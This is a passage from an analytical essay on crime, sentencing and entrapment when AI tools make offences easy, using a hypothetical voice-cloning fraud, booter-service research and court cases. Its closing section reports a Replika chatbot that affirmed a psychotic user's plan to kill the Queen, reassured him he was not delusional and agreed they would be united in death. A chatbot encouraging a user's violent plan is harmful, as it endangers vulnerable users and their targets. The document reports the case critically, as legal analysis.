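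Displacement does happen when a close substitute is available. Clarke describes how Britain required steering locks only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. West Germany required them on all cars, and thefts dropped at once and stayed down. A filter on one image app is like the British rule if a dozen other apps have none, because users can switch to those.

Clarke's closest precedent for Clara's crime is the cloning of mobile phones in the 1990s, when American fraudsters copied phones' identities to make calls at other people's expense. This fraud cost as much as $800 million in 1996. It disappeared after the phone companies changed their systems, without any sign that the fraudsters had moved to the next most common method, getting a phone service with false identity papers. Clarke also cites a review of 102 studies of situational prevention, which found no displacement in 68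 of them and only partial displacement in the rest.

Clarke also draws on suicide in England and Wales, where gas companies gradually removed the poisonous carbon monoxide from household gas. Suicides by gas fell from 2,637 in 1958 to 8 in 1977. Clarke thinks few people switched to other methods, but more may have done so than he thinks, because his figures show that suicides by all other methods rose by about 1,275 over the same years, nearly half the fall in gas suicides. Still, total suicides fell by about a quarter, even though the motive for suicide is as serious as any.

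### Attacks for $10 a month

Long before AI agents existed, anyone with a little money could attack a computer without knowing how. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Illegal services called booters carry out these attacks for subscribers, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many victims are home users, probably people playing games online, and attacks increase during school holidays.

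In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured how police action affected this market. They counted attacks with a network of machines that booters used without knowing they were decoys, and checked the trends against totals that the booters advertised. Their model accounted for seasonal changes and the market's steady growth.

The biggest operation came in December 2018, when the FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 web addresses. Attacks worldwide were about 32% lower than expected for ten weeks. When a popular hackers' forum closed its section for booter adverts in October 2016, attacks fell by about 30% for 13 weeks. The market recovered in each case, and after the December operation the one large booter that survived held about 60% of the market. So many customers moved to other booters, but only after a delay, and some weeks' worth of attacks never happened.

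A cheaper intervention gives better evidence about the customers. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters and warned them that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing through 2017, with a trend slope of 3.2. While the adverts ran, the slope was −0.1. The slope for attacks on targets in the United States, where the adverts didn't appear, rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Collier and colleagues use attacks on British victims as a guide to British attackers, which is reasonable but not exact. Attacks on British targets began growing again later that summer.

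The booters were just as cheap and easy to use during those months. Some potential customers evidently hadn't decided to attack anyone, or hadn't realized that doing so was a crime, and a line of text put them off. Prank apps with cheerful menus may attract similar people.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) describes a wave of police seizures in December 2022 that took offline half of the booters then operating. Police also ran fake booters to make customers distrust the real ones. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the same team wrote that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers. That would be a win only if most of the teenagers did not go on to become committed criminals.

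### What AI has changed so far

Evidence up to early 2026 suggests that AI had not brought many beginners into computer crime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI coding tools mainly helped people who were already skilled, who used them to check errors and write routine code. Unskilled members got little from the tools and preferred ready-made scripts. AI had a larger effect in areas that criminals had already automated, such as networks of fake social media accounts, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

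This is partly because beginners could already rent an attack from a booter service for $10, so there was little skill barrier left for AI to lower. Hughes and colleagues also point out that newcomers want friends and a reputation among hackers, which a chatbot can't provide.

Their finding shouldn't be extended to other wrongs. Before AI, making a convincing fake nude took some skill with editing software, and no service let unskilled people fake a voice the way booters let them attack websites. Hughes and colleagues themselves separate crimes that require some expertise to adapt a model from harms that a public tool makes possible straight away, and they give Grok as an example of such a tool. Grok produced an estimated 190 sexualised images a minute in January 2026, and these can't all have come from people who would otherwise have made them by hand. But the estimate is a count of images,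 so it doesn't show how many people asked for them or how many of those people had done something similar before.

Computer attacks have also changed since Hughes and colleagues wrote. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast a few years earlier that AI would lower the barrier for novice criminals, hackers for hire and political hackers. On 3 November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, though experts had not yet seen attackers exploiting more weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that the rise had begun in September.

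The attackers were using AI agents to run software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said these agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale. Cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to other models kept the price down. But the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the agency said the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want.

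That may mean the same criminals are getting more done, but the NCSC's remark was about what a typical attacker can do, not how many attackers there are. Most trades attract newcomers when the work gets easier, and an organisation that reports an attack seldom knows whether the attacker was experienced or had started that week.

### More crimes or more criminals

The number of crimes, *C*, is the number of offenders, *n*, multiplied by the average number of crimes each commits, *r*:

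*C* = *n* × *r*

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each make 10 calls a month with cloned voices, and a year later the monthly total has risen from 10,000 calls to 30,000. The tool may have drawn 2,000 new people into crime, or the original 1,000 may now make 30 calls each. The families receiving the calls would notice no difference. The tool's maker could have done wrong in either case, but only the first supports the view that ease of use creates new wrongdoers.

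Almost all the evidence so far measures *C*. The German police counted stolen motorcycles, Collier and colleagues counted attacks, and the FBI counts complaints and losses. The motorcycle figures suggest a fall in *n*, because a habitual thief would surely have bought a helmet, but this is an inference, since nobody interviewed the thieves.

Companies' own records would be the most direct way to measure separately how many people misuse a tool and how often each one does. Booters kept databases of their users and of each attack, and many of these have leaked. An AI company could count the accounts that ask for something abusive and how often each one asks. If a few hundred accounts make most of the requests, the misuse comes mainly from heavy users. Thousands of accounts with one request each would look more like casual wrongdoing, although some may belong to experienced abusers who have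 opened new accounts.

To find out whether ease leads people into wrongs they would not otherwise commit, researchers would need to know what users did before they had the tools. Police records could show whether people arrested for voice-cloning fraud are less likely to have previous fraud convictions than those arrested for ordinary telephone fraud. Beginners are probably easier to catch, so changes over time in the share of arrested people with no previous convictions would be more informative than the share in any one year. Anonymous surveys can ask people, including teenagers, whether they have ever made a fake sexual image and whether they had tried to before there was an app for it.

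Sudden changes in a tool would also help show whether ease leads people into misuse. When X restricted Grok in January 2026, researchers with the right data could have checked whether the same people turned to other apps, as the British car thieves turned to older cars. A company can run a smaller version of this test every time it refuses a request. Some users will try a dozen wordings or open an account somewhere else, and would probably have managed without the tool, while others will never ask again.

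## How sentencing treats planning, skill and the use of AI

Judges have to sentence people like Clara without waiting for that research. Under existing rules, criminal courts generally treat planning and skill as reasons for a heavier sentence, which should help Clara because she needed little of either.

### Planned frauds and opportunistic ones

Judges in England and Wales sentence fraud under a guideline that the independent Sentencing Council issued in 2014. They first place the offender at one of three levels of culpability. Significant planning, a sophisticated offence or a leading role in a group points to the highest level. An opportunistic one-off offence with little or no planning points to the lowest. The father's $10,000 falls in the band for losses of £5,000 to £20,000, where the starting point is 18 months in prison at the highest level, 26 weeks at the middle level and a community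 order, such as unpaid work, at the lowest.

Petra practised for weeks, so she belongs in the top level. Hugh probably does too, since he planned the fraud and led a group of two. Clara is harder to place because she planned very little and rang one family, but her near-perfect copy of a daughter's voice was sophisticated. The guideline lists sophistication and significant planning as a single factor, because the two usually went together before AI. When factors point to different levels, the judge has to balance them. If that put Clara in the middle level, her starting point would be a year shorter than Petra's.

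American federal courts use a points system. A judge adds up an "offence level", and a table converts it into an advisory range of months. For insider trading, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) separates organised schemes from "fortuitous or opportunistic" trades and sets a minimum of level 14 for the schemes. To tell the two apart, judges may consider how long the offence lasted and how much work went into getting the information and hiding the crime.

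### Sophisticated means and special skill

For fraud, section 2B1.1(b)(10) of the manual adds two levels if the offence involved "sophisticated means" and the defendant intentionally used or caused them. If the offence level is still below 12, the judge raises it to 12. Sophisticated means are "especially complex or especially intricate" conduct in carrying out or hiding the offence. The manual's examples are a telemarketing fraud with its main office in one jurisdiction and its callers in another, and the use of shell companies or offshore accounts to hide money.

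These are all examples of complicated organisation, and Clara organised almost nothing. A prosecutor could argue that voice cloning is extremely intricate, but the intricacy is in the software, and Clara only uploaded a clip. Until 2015, the increase applied if the offence as a whole was sophisticated. The Commission then added the requirement about the defendant's own intentional conduct so that the increase would reflect that person's culpability.

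Section 3B1.3 adds two levels for anyone who abused a position of trust or used a special skill in a way that "significantly facilitated" the crime (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill*, 2013). A special skill is one that the public lacks and that usually takes substantial education, training or licensing, like a pilot's or a chemist's. Judges applied the section in only 1,145 of 66,130 cases, or 1.7%, in fiscal year 2025 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Chapter Three Adjustments*).

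Petra's impression of one woman probably isn't a special skill, and Clara has no skill. The nearest precedent for Clara's case is *United States v. Lee* (2002), in which a man copied the Honolulu Marathon's website and collected entry fees through the copy. A federal appeals court overturned the special-skill increase to his sentence because his computer skills were too ordinary.

### Which reasons survive when a tool supplies the skill

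Judges have three different reasons to count effort against an offender, and AI affects each differently.

Planning is evidence of an offender's resolve, as Petra's practice was. When a tool makes planning unnecessary, that evidence is missing, and the sentence should depend on other evidence of what the offender wanted.

Skill can also make a crime harder to detect. The manual gives this reason for its minimum of level 12, saying that frauds using foreign accounts are "difficult to detect" and costly to investigate. The reason still applies when AI supplies the skill, because it doesn't matter to a deceived father whether the caller practiced or used an app. But a good tool doesn't always make the offender harder to catch. Hugh's mimic might confess to the police, and the company that made Clara's tool may have her account, her payment details and the clip she uploaded. Someone who runs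 a free voice model on a home computer leaves no witness and no company records.

The last reason is that trained people who misuse their skills betray a trust. A chemist who makes poison misuses knowledge that others gave her for good purposes. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Role in the Offense* (2005) explains that people who abuse positions of trust or special skills "generally are viewed as more culpable". Nobody trained or licensed Clara, so this reason doesn't apply to her. It would apply to an engineer at the cloning company who used his access to bypass the permission check.

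Drug sentencing shows the risk of treating skill as a sign of culpability. When Congress set penalties for methamphetamine in 1988, the drug was seldom more than 50% pure, and courts took people who sold very pure methamphetamine to be high in the supply chain. Now almost all of it is more than 90% pure. High-level suppliers' drugs averaged 95.2% purity and those of drug organisations' employees averaged 93.3%, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025), a notice of proposed changes, so purity no longer distinguishes a boss from a courier. A convincing fake voice could likewise stop being a sign of expertise, since a caller now needs only an app to produce one.

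### The telephone fraud under the current guidelines

Suppose an American jury convicts Petra, Hugh and Clara of one count each of wire fraud, and none has a criminal record. Wire fraud carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, so each starts at offense level 7. Under the loss table that took effect on 1 November 2026 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines*, 2026), a loss of more than $9,000 adds two levels, which brings each of them to level 9.

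The old threshold was $6,500, so the change doesn't affect a $10,000 fraud, but an $8,000 fraud no longer adds any levels. Courts generally apply the guidelines in force on the day of sentencing, as ArentFox Schiff's *Inflation as Good News* explains.

The months below come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table*.

| | Calculation | Offence level | Advisory range |
|---|---|---|---|
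| Petra | 7 + 2 | 9 | 4 to 10 months |
| Hugh | 7 + 2, + 2 for organising an accomplice | 11 | 8 to 14 months |
| Clara, if cloning is not sophisticated means | 7 + 2 | 9 | 4 to 10 months |
| Clara, if cloning is sophisticated means | 7 + 2 + 2 = 11, raised to the minimum of 12 | 12 | 10 to 16 months |

The sophisticated-means finding more than doubles the bottom of Clara's range. At level 9, a judge following the guidelines could replace prison with probation that includes at least four months of home detention or something similar. At level 12, she would have to serve at least five months in prison. The finding matters most in small frauds because it sets a minimum level. In a $100,000 fraud, which starts at 13, it adds only two levels.

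Hugh gets two extra levels for leading another criminal. Clara doesn't get this increase, because an app can't be a criminal participant, although it did the mimic's job. This is the only place where the guidelines clearly treat the easier method more leniently. The increase exists because organisers of groups tend to be more dangerous, which may not be true of a man who hired one mimic once.

Most defendants plead guilty, which takes off two levels here. Many first offenders get another two off if they meet conditions such as not causing the victim substantial financial hardship. With both reductions, Clara would be at level 5 without the sophisticated-means increase and level 8 with it. The range for both levels is 0 to 6 months, so the increase would not change her range. Hugh can't get the first-offender reduction because organisers are excluded, so he would be at level 9, with a range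 of 4 to 10 months.

Prosecutors could make all of this almost irrelevant by adding a charge of aggravated identity theft. The charge covers people who use someone else's identity to commit fraud, and it adds two years in prison to the sentence for the fraud itself. All three frauds depended on impersonating a real woman, so Petra, Hugh and Clara would face the same two extra years.

The guidelines punish scale much more harshly. Suppose again that Clara's software calls 2,000 families and 20 of them pay $10,000 each. The actual loss of $200,000 adds eight levels, and having ten or more victims adds two, which brings the total to 17 and the range to 24 to 30 months. But judges must use the intended loss if it is greater than the actual loss. If Clara "purposely sought" $10,000 from every family, the intended loss is $20 million. That adds 20 levels instead of eight, which brings the total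 to 29 and the range to 87 to 108 months. Her lawyer would argue that she never expected more than a few families to pay. Either way, the guidelines already punish automated fraud severely without mentioning AI.

The loss table counts only harm that can be measured in money, and the manual expressly excludes emotional distress. A fraudster who sells a man a worthless $10,000 investment therefore gets the same increase for loss as one who terrifies him into paying $10,000 by making him believe his daughter is in jail.

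### The proposal on "advanced or emerging technologies"

In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed a new definition of "sophisticated means", which can increase a sentence. People had complained that judges were applying the increase to commonplace technologies, and the Department of Justice wanted it to cover more kinds of crime. One option would have deleted the increase from the fraud, tax and money-laundering guidelines and created a general one for all federal offences. The other would have kept it where it was and updated its wording.

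Both options defined sophisticated means as committing or hiding an offence with "a greater level of complexity than typical for an offense of that nature", which could include using "advanced or emerging technologies". The Commission asked for comments on limiting that phrase either to uses that everyday users don't routinely make of a technology or to using it "in a more specialized, elaborate, or unusual way than an ordinary user would". The Commission added in the definition that offenders often use sophisticated means to increase the scale of a crime or make it especially hard to detect.

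Clara would probably have avoided the increase under either limit, because she used a cloning app in the way its makers intended. Someone who connected cloned voices to automatic dialling and moved the money through a chain of accounts probably would not have. Because the increase depended on a comparison with a typical offence, it would also have applied less and less to voice cloning as more fraudsters used it.

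The Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm and policy centre that favours free enterprise, gave the definition "two cheers" in its *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). It accepted the parts about scale and detection because a fraud that reaches more people or hides the culprit is worse for victims and society. It objected to the words about technology, arguing that if the Commission meant AI, it should say so and explain why AI makes a difference. Otherwise, it warned, a fraudster might get a longer sentence for driving a newly fuel-efficient car.

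The car is a weak example, because both proposed limits required unusual use of technology, and driving to a crime is not unusual. But the lawyers were right to ask what the reference to technology added. The rest of the definition already covers new tools that let an offender reach more victims or avoid the police, and newness alone is a poor reason for a longer sentence.

The Commission didn't adopt either option. On 16 April 2026, it voted for the inflation adjustment and several modest changes (Bishop, 2026, *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*). It also left out a plan to count non-financial harm to victims of economic crime, which might have covered the father's terror. The Washington Legal Foundation had opposed that plan too. An amendment needs four votes, and the Commission had only five voting members at the time.

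The old definition therefore still applies. In August the U.S. Sentencing Commission set its priorities for the year to May 2027, and its *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) does not list sophisticated means. The subject could come back, because the priorities include a general evaluation of the guidelines before their 40th anniversary.

On the same day, the Commission approved heavier penalties for certain offences involving drones, carrying out an instruction from Congress in the SAFER SKIES Act (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026). The penalties take effect in March 2027 unless Congress intervenes. Congress could give a similar instruction about AI.

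### Italy's aggravating circumstance

Italy has gone further. Law 132 of 23 September 2025 adds the use of AI to the general aggravating circumstances in the criminal code, which can apply to almost any crime. Using AI is not enough by itself. According to Negri, in *New anti-deep fake law*, the judge must also find at least one of the following:

- the AI system was an "insidious means" of committing the crime
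- its use hindered public or private defence, meaning the ability of the authorities or the victim to protect against the crime
- its use made the consequences of the crime worse

Judges decide this case by case and may call on experts. An ordinary aggravating circumstance in Italy can increase a sentence by up to a third.

Clara would probably meet the first two conditions, since a father has little defence against his daughter's voice. She wouldn't meet the third, because the father lost the same $10,000 that Petra would have taken. A fraudster who used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in a letter should meet none of them.

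Italy's criminal code has long punished murder by poison or other "insidious means" more severely than most murders. Poisoning takes hardly any strength, but nobody thinks that excuses the poisoner. Her crime is worse because the victim doesn't know he needs to defend himself. A cloned voice also keeps the victim from recognizing the danger, and this is a better reason to punish Clara severely than her use of AI.

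But if Petra's impression was good enough to fool the father, it was as insidious as Clara's copy, and the new provision doesn't cover her because she used her own voice. Italian fraud law already had a fairer rule. It sets a heavier penalty for fraudsters who make a victim fear an imaginary danger, which could cover all three versions of the telephone call.

The law also sets specific penalties for some crimes. Apa and Marchisotti (2025), in *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement*, list two to seven years in prison and fines of up to €6 million for manipulating markets with AI. Using AI to deceive people in an offence against citizens' political rights carries two to six years. A new offence carries one to five years for causing someone unjust harm, financial or not, by spreading, without that person's consent, AI-made images, video or voices that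 could pass as genuine.

American law on fake sexual images depends less on the tool used. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or forged. For pictures of adults, the maximum sentence is two years in prison in either case. The definition of a forgery covers images made with AI or other software, so a man who spends a week editing a colleague's photograph faces the same maximum as one who types a request into an undressing app.

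Italy's judicial council also warned in its opinion on the law that when an offender leaves an AI system to choose which crime to commit, it is hard to prove that he intended that crime. A similar problem arises in Carro and Lagnado's story about the user who told an AI system only to make money.

### Bills in the US Congress

American legislators have mostly proposed raising maximum penalties. In November 2025, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in the House. It would raise the maximum penalties for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering committed with AI, with fines of up to $2 million in some cases. Another House bill from 2025, the QUIET Act, would make callers disclose when a robocall uses AI and would double the penalties for using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud.

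Neither bill as introduced has conditions like Italy's, which require AI to have made the victim's position worse. A higher maximum would have almost no effect on Clara's sentence, because she already faces up to 20 years for wire fraud and her advisory range is at most 10 to 16 months. To lengthen her sentence, Congress would have to set a minimum or instruct the Commission to add levels, as it did for drones.

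### Greater blame, greater harm or deterrence

A law that punished greater culpability would base the sentence on what the offender intended and understood. Italy's first two conditions come closest to this, if judges apply them to people who chose AI because victims can't defend themselves against it. The third condition is about harm. Laws that increase a sentence simply because the offender used AI depend on neither culpability nor harm. Under such a law, Clara would get a heavier sentence than Petra even though they had the same intention and caused the same loss.

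Deterrence is a better justification for them. Suppose an offender cares nothing for the victim and simply weighs gains against costs. Let *G* be the gain, *C* the burden of the effort, *p* the chance of being caught and *S* how bad the punishment would be for her. She commits the crime if

*G* > *C* + *pS*

As before, the money is worth 10, and the burden of practice is 6 for Petra and about 0 for Clara. If one fraudster in ten is caught, any punishment worse than 40 will deter Petra, but it takes one worse than 100 to deter Clara. The weeks of practice used to deter some fraud, so once a tool removes them, the threat of punishment has to provide that deterrence too.

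But that would punish Clara two and a half times as severely as Petra, when Clara is no more to blame and possibly less. The American legal scholar Norval Morris argued that what an offender deserves should set the upper and lower limits of a sentence, and that aims such as deterrence may only influence the choice within those limits. On his view, a judge could give Clara a slightly longer sentence than Petra to discourage imitators, but not one two and a half times as long.

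Under the formula, Clara would also be deterred with the punishment at 40 if the chance of being caught rose from 10% to just over 25%. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. The British adverts that warned would-be buyers of denial-of-service attacks seem to have worked without any change in the penalties. For voice cloning, the equivalent would be an on-screen message telling Clara that the company has recorded who made the copy and will give her details to the police if they ask.

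## Entrapment: whether being tempted excuses

Besides warning Clara that they can trace her, the police could run a voice-cloning app themselves and arrest anyone who used it for fraud. If they caught Clara this way, her lawyer would probably argue entrapment. In American law, entrapment is a complete defence, so it leads to an acquittal and not just a shorter sentence. English law has no such defence, though a judge can stop a prosecution if the police have behaved badly enough.

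Although the police had nothing to do with Clara's actual fraud, the entrapment defence still matters for her because it acquits competent adults who knew what they were doing and acted without any threat. If a tempting offer can excuse them, a tempting tool might excuse her.

### The defendant's readiness and the government's conduct

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sherman v. United States* (1958), Kalchinian, a government informer facing drug charges himself, met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were apparently being treated for addiction. After several chance meetings, Kalchinian said his treatment wasn't working and asked Sherman where he could get drugs. Sherman refused, then evaded the question, then hesitated, and finally gave in. He bought drugs and shared them with Kalchinian at cost plus expenses, and apparently started using again himself. He was sentenced to ten years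 in prison for the sales.

All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, but for two reasons. Chief Justice Earl Warren and the majority asked whether Sherman was predisposed, meaning ready to commit the crime before the government approached him. Lawyers call this the subjective test. The police had found no drugs in Sherman's apartment, and there was no significant evidence that he had made a profit. His two drug convictions were five and nine years old and proved little about a man who was trying to quit drugs.

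Justice Felix Frankfurter and three others thought that Sherman's character was irrelevant. In their view, temptation does not make a crime any less criminal, but courts should refuse to convict if the government used unacceptable methods. Under this objective test, the police may offer only inducements that are likely to attract people already willing to commit the crime. If the police approach two suspects in the same way, both should get the same verdict, even if one has a criminal record.

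The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Russell* (1973) is closer to Clara's case, because the government supplied the means of the crime but not the idea. An undercover agent visited Russell and two other men, who were making methamphetamine, and offered them a legal chemical they needed in return for half of the drug. The chemical was scarce, partly because the agent's own bureau had asked suppliers to stop selling it. An appeals court threw out Russell's conviction because it thought the government had taken too large a part in the crime. The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by five votes to four. The men could get the chemical without the agent, who had seen an empty bottle of it on his first visit, and Russell conceded that the jury could have found him predisposed to commit the crime.

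In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the government made a man willing to commit a crime as well as giving him the opportunity. Jacobson had ordered two magazines with photographs of nude boys when federal law allowed it. After Congress banned such purchases, two government agencies found his name on the bookshop's mailing list and wrote to him for 26 months, posing as five organisations and a pen pal. One of their catalogues claimed that its sales paid for lobbying in defence of free speech. He eventually ordered from it, and a jury convicted him.

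The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, again by five votes to four, because prosecutors had not proved that Jacobson's predisposition to commit the crime was independent of the government's letters. Juries usually decide whether there was entrapment, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases* explains, but here the justices did. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, noting that Jacobson had placed an order both times the government gave him a chance to buy illegal material.

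A man named Gendron received many of the same fake catalogues as Jacobson. He ordered eagerly and asked about a bulk discount, so an appeals court found him predisposed and upheld his conviction. Both men would have been acquitted under the objective test, since the government treated them in much the same way.

Under the subjective test, a court asks what a defendant would have done if the government had left him alone, much as we might ask what Clara would have done if voice cloning had not existed. Luke William Hunt, a philosopher and former FBI agent, is skeptical that a court can know this beyond reasonable doubt. In *The Possible World Defense*, on the Blog of the APA, he imagines Michael, who gives up sugary coffee on his doctor's advice until a café owner tempts him into buying one. The owner says that Michael would have bought one somewhere else anyway. But even a heavier breakfast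 might have changed what Michael did, so Hunt wants courts to examine police tactics instead.

Courts can judge whether a defendant was ready to commit a crime partly by how quickly they agreed to it. Sherman's repeated refusals helped him, and Gendron's enthusiasm counted against him. If an undercover officer had offered Clara a cloned voice and she had used it for fraud within five minutes, a jury would probably have taken her speed as a sign that she was ready.

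### The same temptation from a private person

Suppose two men with clean records each accept a stranger's offer of the security codes to a warehouse and steal from it. One stranger is a thief, and the other is an undercover officer seeking an arrest. Neither man had considered such a crime before or suspects that the police might be involved. The man tempted by the officer may be acquitted because of entrapment, but the man tempted by the thief has no such defence, even though both had the same thoughts and did the same thing.

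The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe (2005), in *The Government Beguiled Me*, calls this the problem of private entrapment. A New York court raised the problem in 1864, when it became the first in the country to consider the entrapment defence. It rejected the defence, reasoning that God had not excused Eve when she said that the serpent beguiled her.

Yaffe thinks the objective test only postpones the problem, though it seems to solve it because a thief can't be guilty of government misconduct. Driving too fast is wrong only because it risks hurting people, which is bad. Likewise, if the police must not risk trapping people who weren't ready to commit a crime, there must be something bad about trapping them. The natural explanation is that such people don't deserve punishment, but then the thief's target doesn't deserve it either.

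Yaffe's own solution begins by explaining how offenders can be said to bring punishment on themselves when they rarely want it. The law requires everyone to treat an act's illegality as a reason against doing it, and an offender acts despite that reason or without thinking about it. Yaffe argues that people deserve punishment only if this requirement applied to them, with enough force, at some point while they were deciding to act.

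The requirement weakens if every option is illegal. If you will lose $100 whatever you do, the loss gives you no reason to prefer one option to another. Yaffe calls this the canceling effect. If a state banned both killing in self-defence and letting oneself be killed, a person under attack would have only illegal options, so he wouldn't deserve punishment for choosing one of them.

Police who set a trap can produce a weaker version of this effect. They want their target to break the law, so if he refuses one offer, they try another. In a 1915 case, immigration agents posing as corrupt gave Woo Wai stronger and stronger assurances that he wouldn't be caught smuggling people into the country. A private tempter usually wants money and doesn't care whether the act is illegal. Yaffe imagines a change in the law that makes half of the items in Jacobson's catalogues legal. A private seller would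 keep sending the same catalogues, but the government would remove everything that Jacobson could lawfully buy. The government's target therefore finds it harder to avoid breaking the law.

A predisposed person was already considering this kind of crime before the police arrived, when its illegality was still a full reason not to commit it. Yaffe concludes that he deserves punishment however hard the police then tried to persuade him.

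The canceling effect can be put in numbers. If a man accepts the first offer, he certainly commits a crime. If he refuses, there is still a chance, *q*, that he will accept a later one, so refusing reduces the probability of a crime by

1 − *q*

If a thief would ask only once more, *q* might be 0.1, and refusing would reduce the probability by 0.9. If police would keep trying for two years, *q* might be 0.8, and refusing would reduce it by only 0.2.

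However, *q* depends on the man's own willingness to give in. He could refuse every offer and never break the law. Yaffe points out that every way of getting what the police promise involves a crime, but the man can always go without it. If a high *q* made him less deserving of punishment, he would benefit from being willing to say yes tomorrow. Someone who accepted the same first offer but would have refused all the later ones would deserve more punishment than he does.

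This objection seems to me fatal to the explanation, and Yaffe concedes two further difficulties.

He cannot say how much canceling is enough to make punishment undeserved, so he hasn't shown that the difference between the two tempters is large enough to matter. He also accepts that if a private group pursued offenders as persistently as the police do, its targets would be excused too, although the law gives them no defence.

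Frankfurter's explanation is simpler. The two warehouse thieves are equally to blame, as we would expect if blame depends on quality of will, but the police have also wronged one of them. Yaffe replies that unless people who weren't ready to commit the crime are less culpable, trapping them is only an inefficient use of police time. But a man who goes to prison for a crime that officials worked to bring about has a much more serious complaint than wasted police time.

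### Doors, temptations and traps

For Yaffe, tempting someone takes more than giving them an opportunity. The tempter has to present the act as the crime it is, for example by asking, "Why don't you steal that stuff?" If the police only leave a door unlocked and hide nearby to see who steals, the thief can't plead entrapment, because nobody suggested stealing.

Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022), in *Entrapment, temptation and virtue testing*, classify cases by what the tempter intends and communicates. In entrapment, the tempter procures the wrong, for example by requesting or recommending it, so that the person who commits it can be prosecuted or exposed. An undercover officer who asks a dealer for drugs is one example. In intentional temptation, the tempter wants someone to feel the urge to do wrong but doesn't ask them to do it, as when an officer posing as a frail pensioner drops cash in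 front of a mugger. A virtue tester need not even want the other person to feel tempted. Someone might leave money on a desk to prove that a colleague is honest, hoping that she won't be tempted.

Hill and colleagues argue that entrapment is the hardest of these to justify, because anyone who asks someone to do wrong allies himself with the wrong. The person who did it can fairly complain, "But you asked me to," which is a better complaint than "You made it look attractive." They treat the blame of the person who gave in as a separate question from whether the tempter's conduct was justified. The philosopher Paul Hughes had argued that temptation divides a person's will and so undermines the autonomy that responsibility requires. Hill and colleagues answer that a temptation someone can resist need not undermine her autonomy, and that even if it partly does, she is still partly to blame.

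### Four kinds of AI tool

These distinctions help to sort the ways in which an AI tool might lead someone into a crime.

| | What the user meets | Closest to | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general voice-cloning app | A useful tool that makes no mention of fraud | An unlocked door | None |
| An app advertised for undressing photographs | An invitation to do the wrong itself | A temptation | None from the invitation alone |
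| A chatbot that encourages a user's criminal plan | Approval of the user's own idea | A temptation, though perhaps nobody intended it | Only something separate, such as mental illness |
| An AI persona run by the police | An offer that waits, or one that pursues | An unlocked door if it waits, entrapment if it wears down reluctant people | In the United States, a complete defence for people who weren't ready |

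Clara's app is like an unlocked door. It offered her a copy of a voice, but she thought of the fraud herself. Its maker wasn't even trying to find out whether she was honest. *Russell* suggests that people who are ready to commit a crime have no excuse even when a government agent supplies them with a scarce ingredient.

An advertisement that invites men to use AI to undress any woman they know in pictures is a temptation in Yaffe's sense. Hill and colleagues would say that the advertiser tries to procure the wrong even though he has no particular customer in mind, because their account covers a billboard that urges passers-by to do something wrong. It isn't entrapment, since he wants subscriptions and doesn't plan to expose anyone. It would be entrapment if he kept the pictures to blackmail his customers.

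The invitation doesn't help the customer's case and may even hurt it, because it makes plain what he is about to do. Owen, who found his cruel prank in a cheerful menu, could say he hadn't thought of it as cruel, but a customer who answers this advertisement can hardly say the same.

### The chatbot and the crossbow

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a chatbot companion, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He had created Sarai on Replika, an app for designing and talking to artificial companions.

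*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describes some of the messages. Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked if he was mad or delusional, it replied that it didn't think so. Three days before his arrest, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve, it agreed that the two of them would be united in death.

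Two psychiatrists thought the chatbot made some difference. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, said that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, said that its supportive replies might have strengthened Chail's intentions, but he didn't think anything he had identified reduced Chail's culpability.

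Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the time he entered the castle grounds but still bore significant responsibility. Early in 2021, before he was ill, Chail had thought of killing the Queen, and he had applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to her. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot encouraged a plan that already existed.

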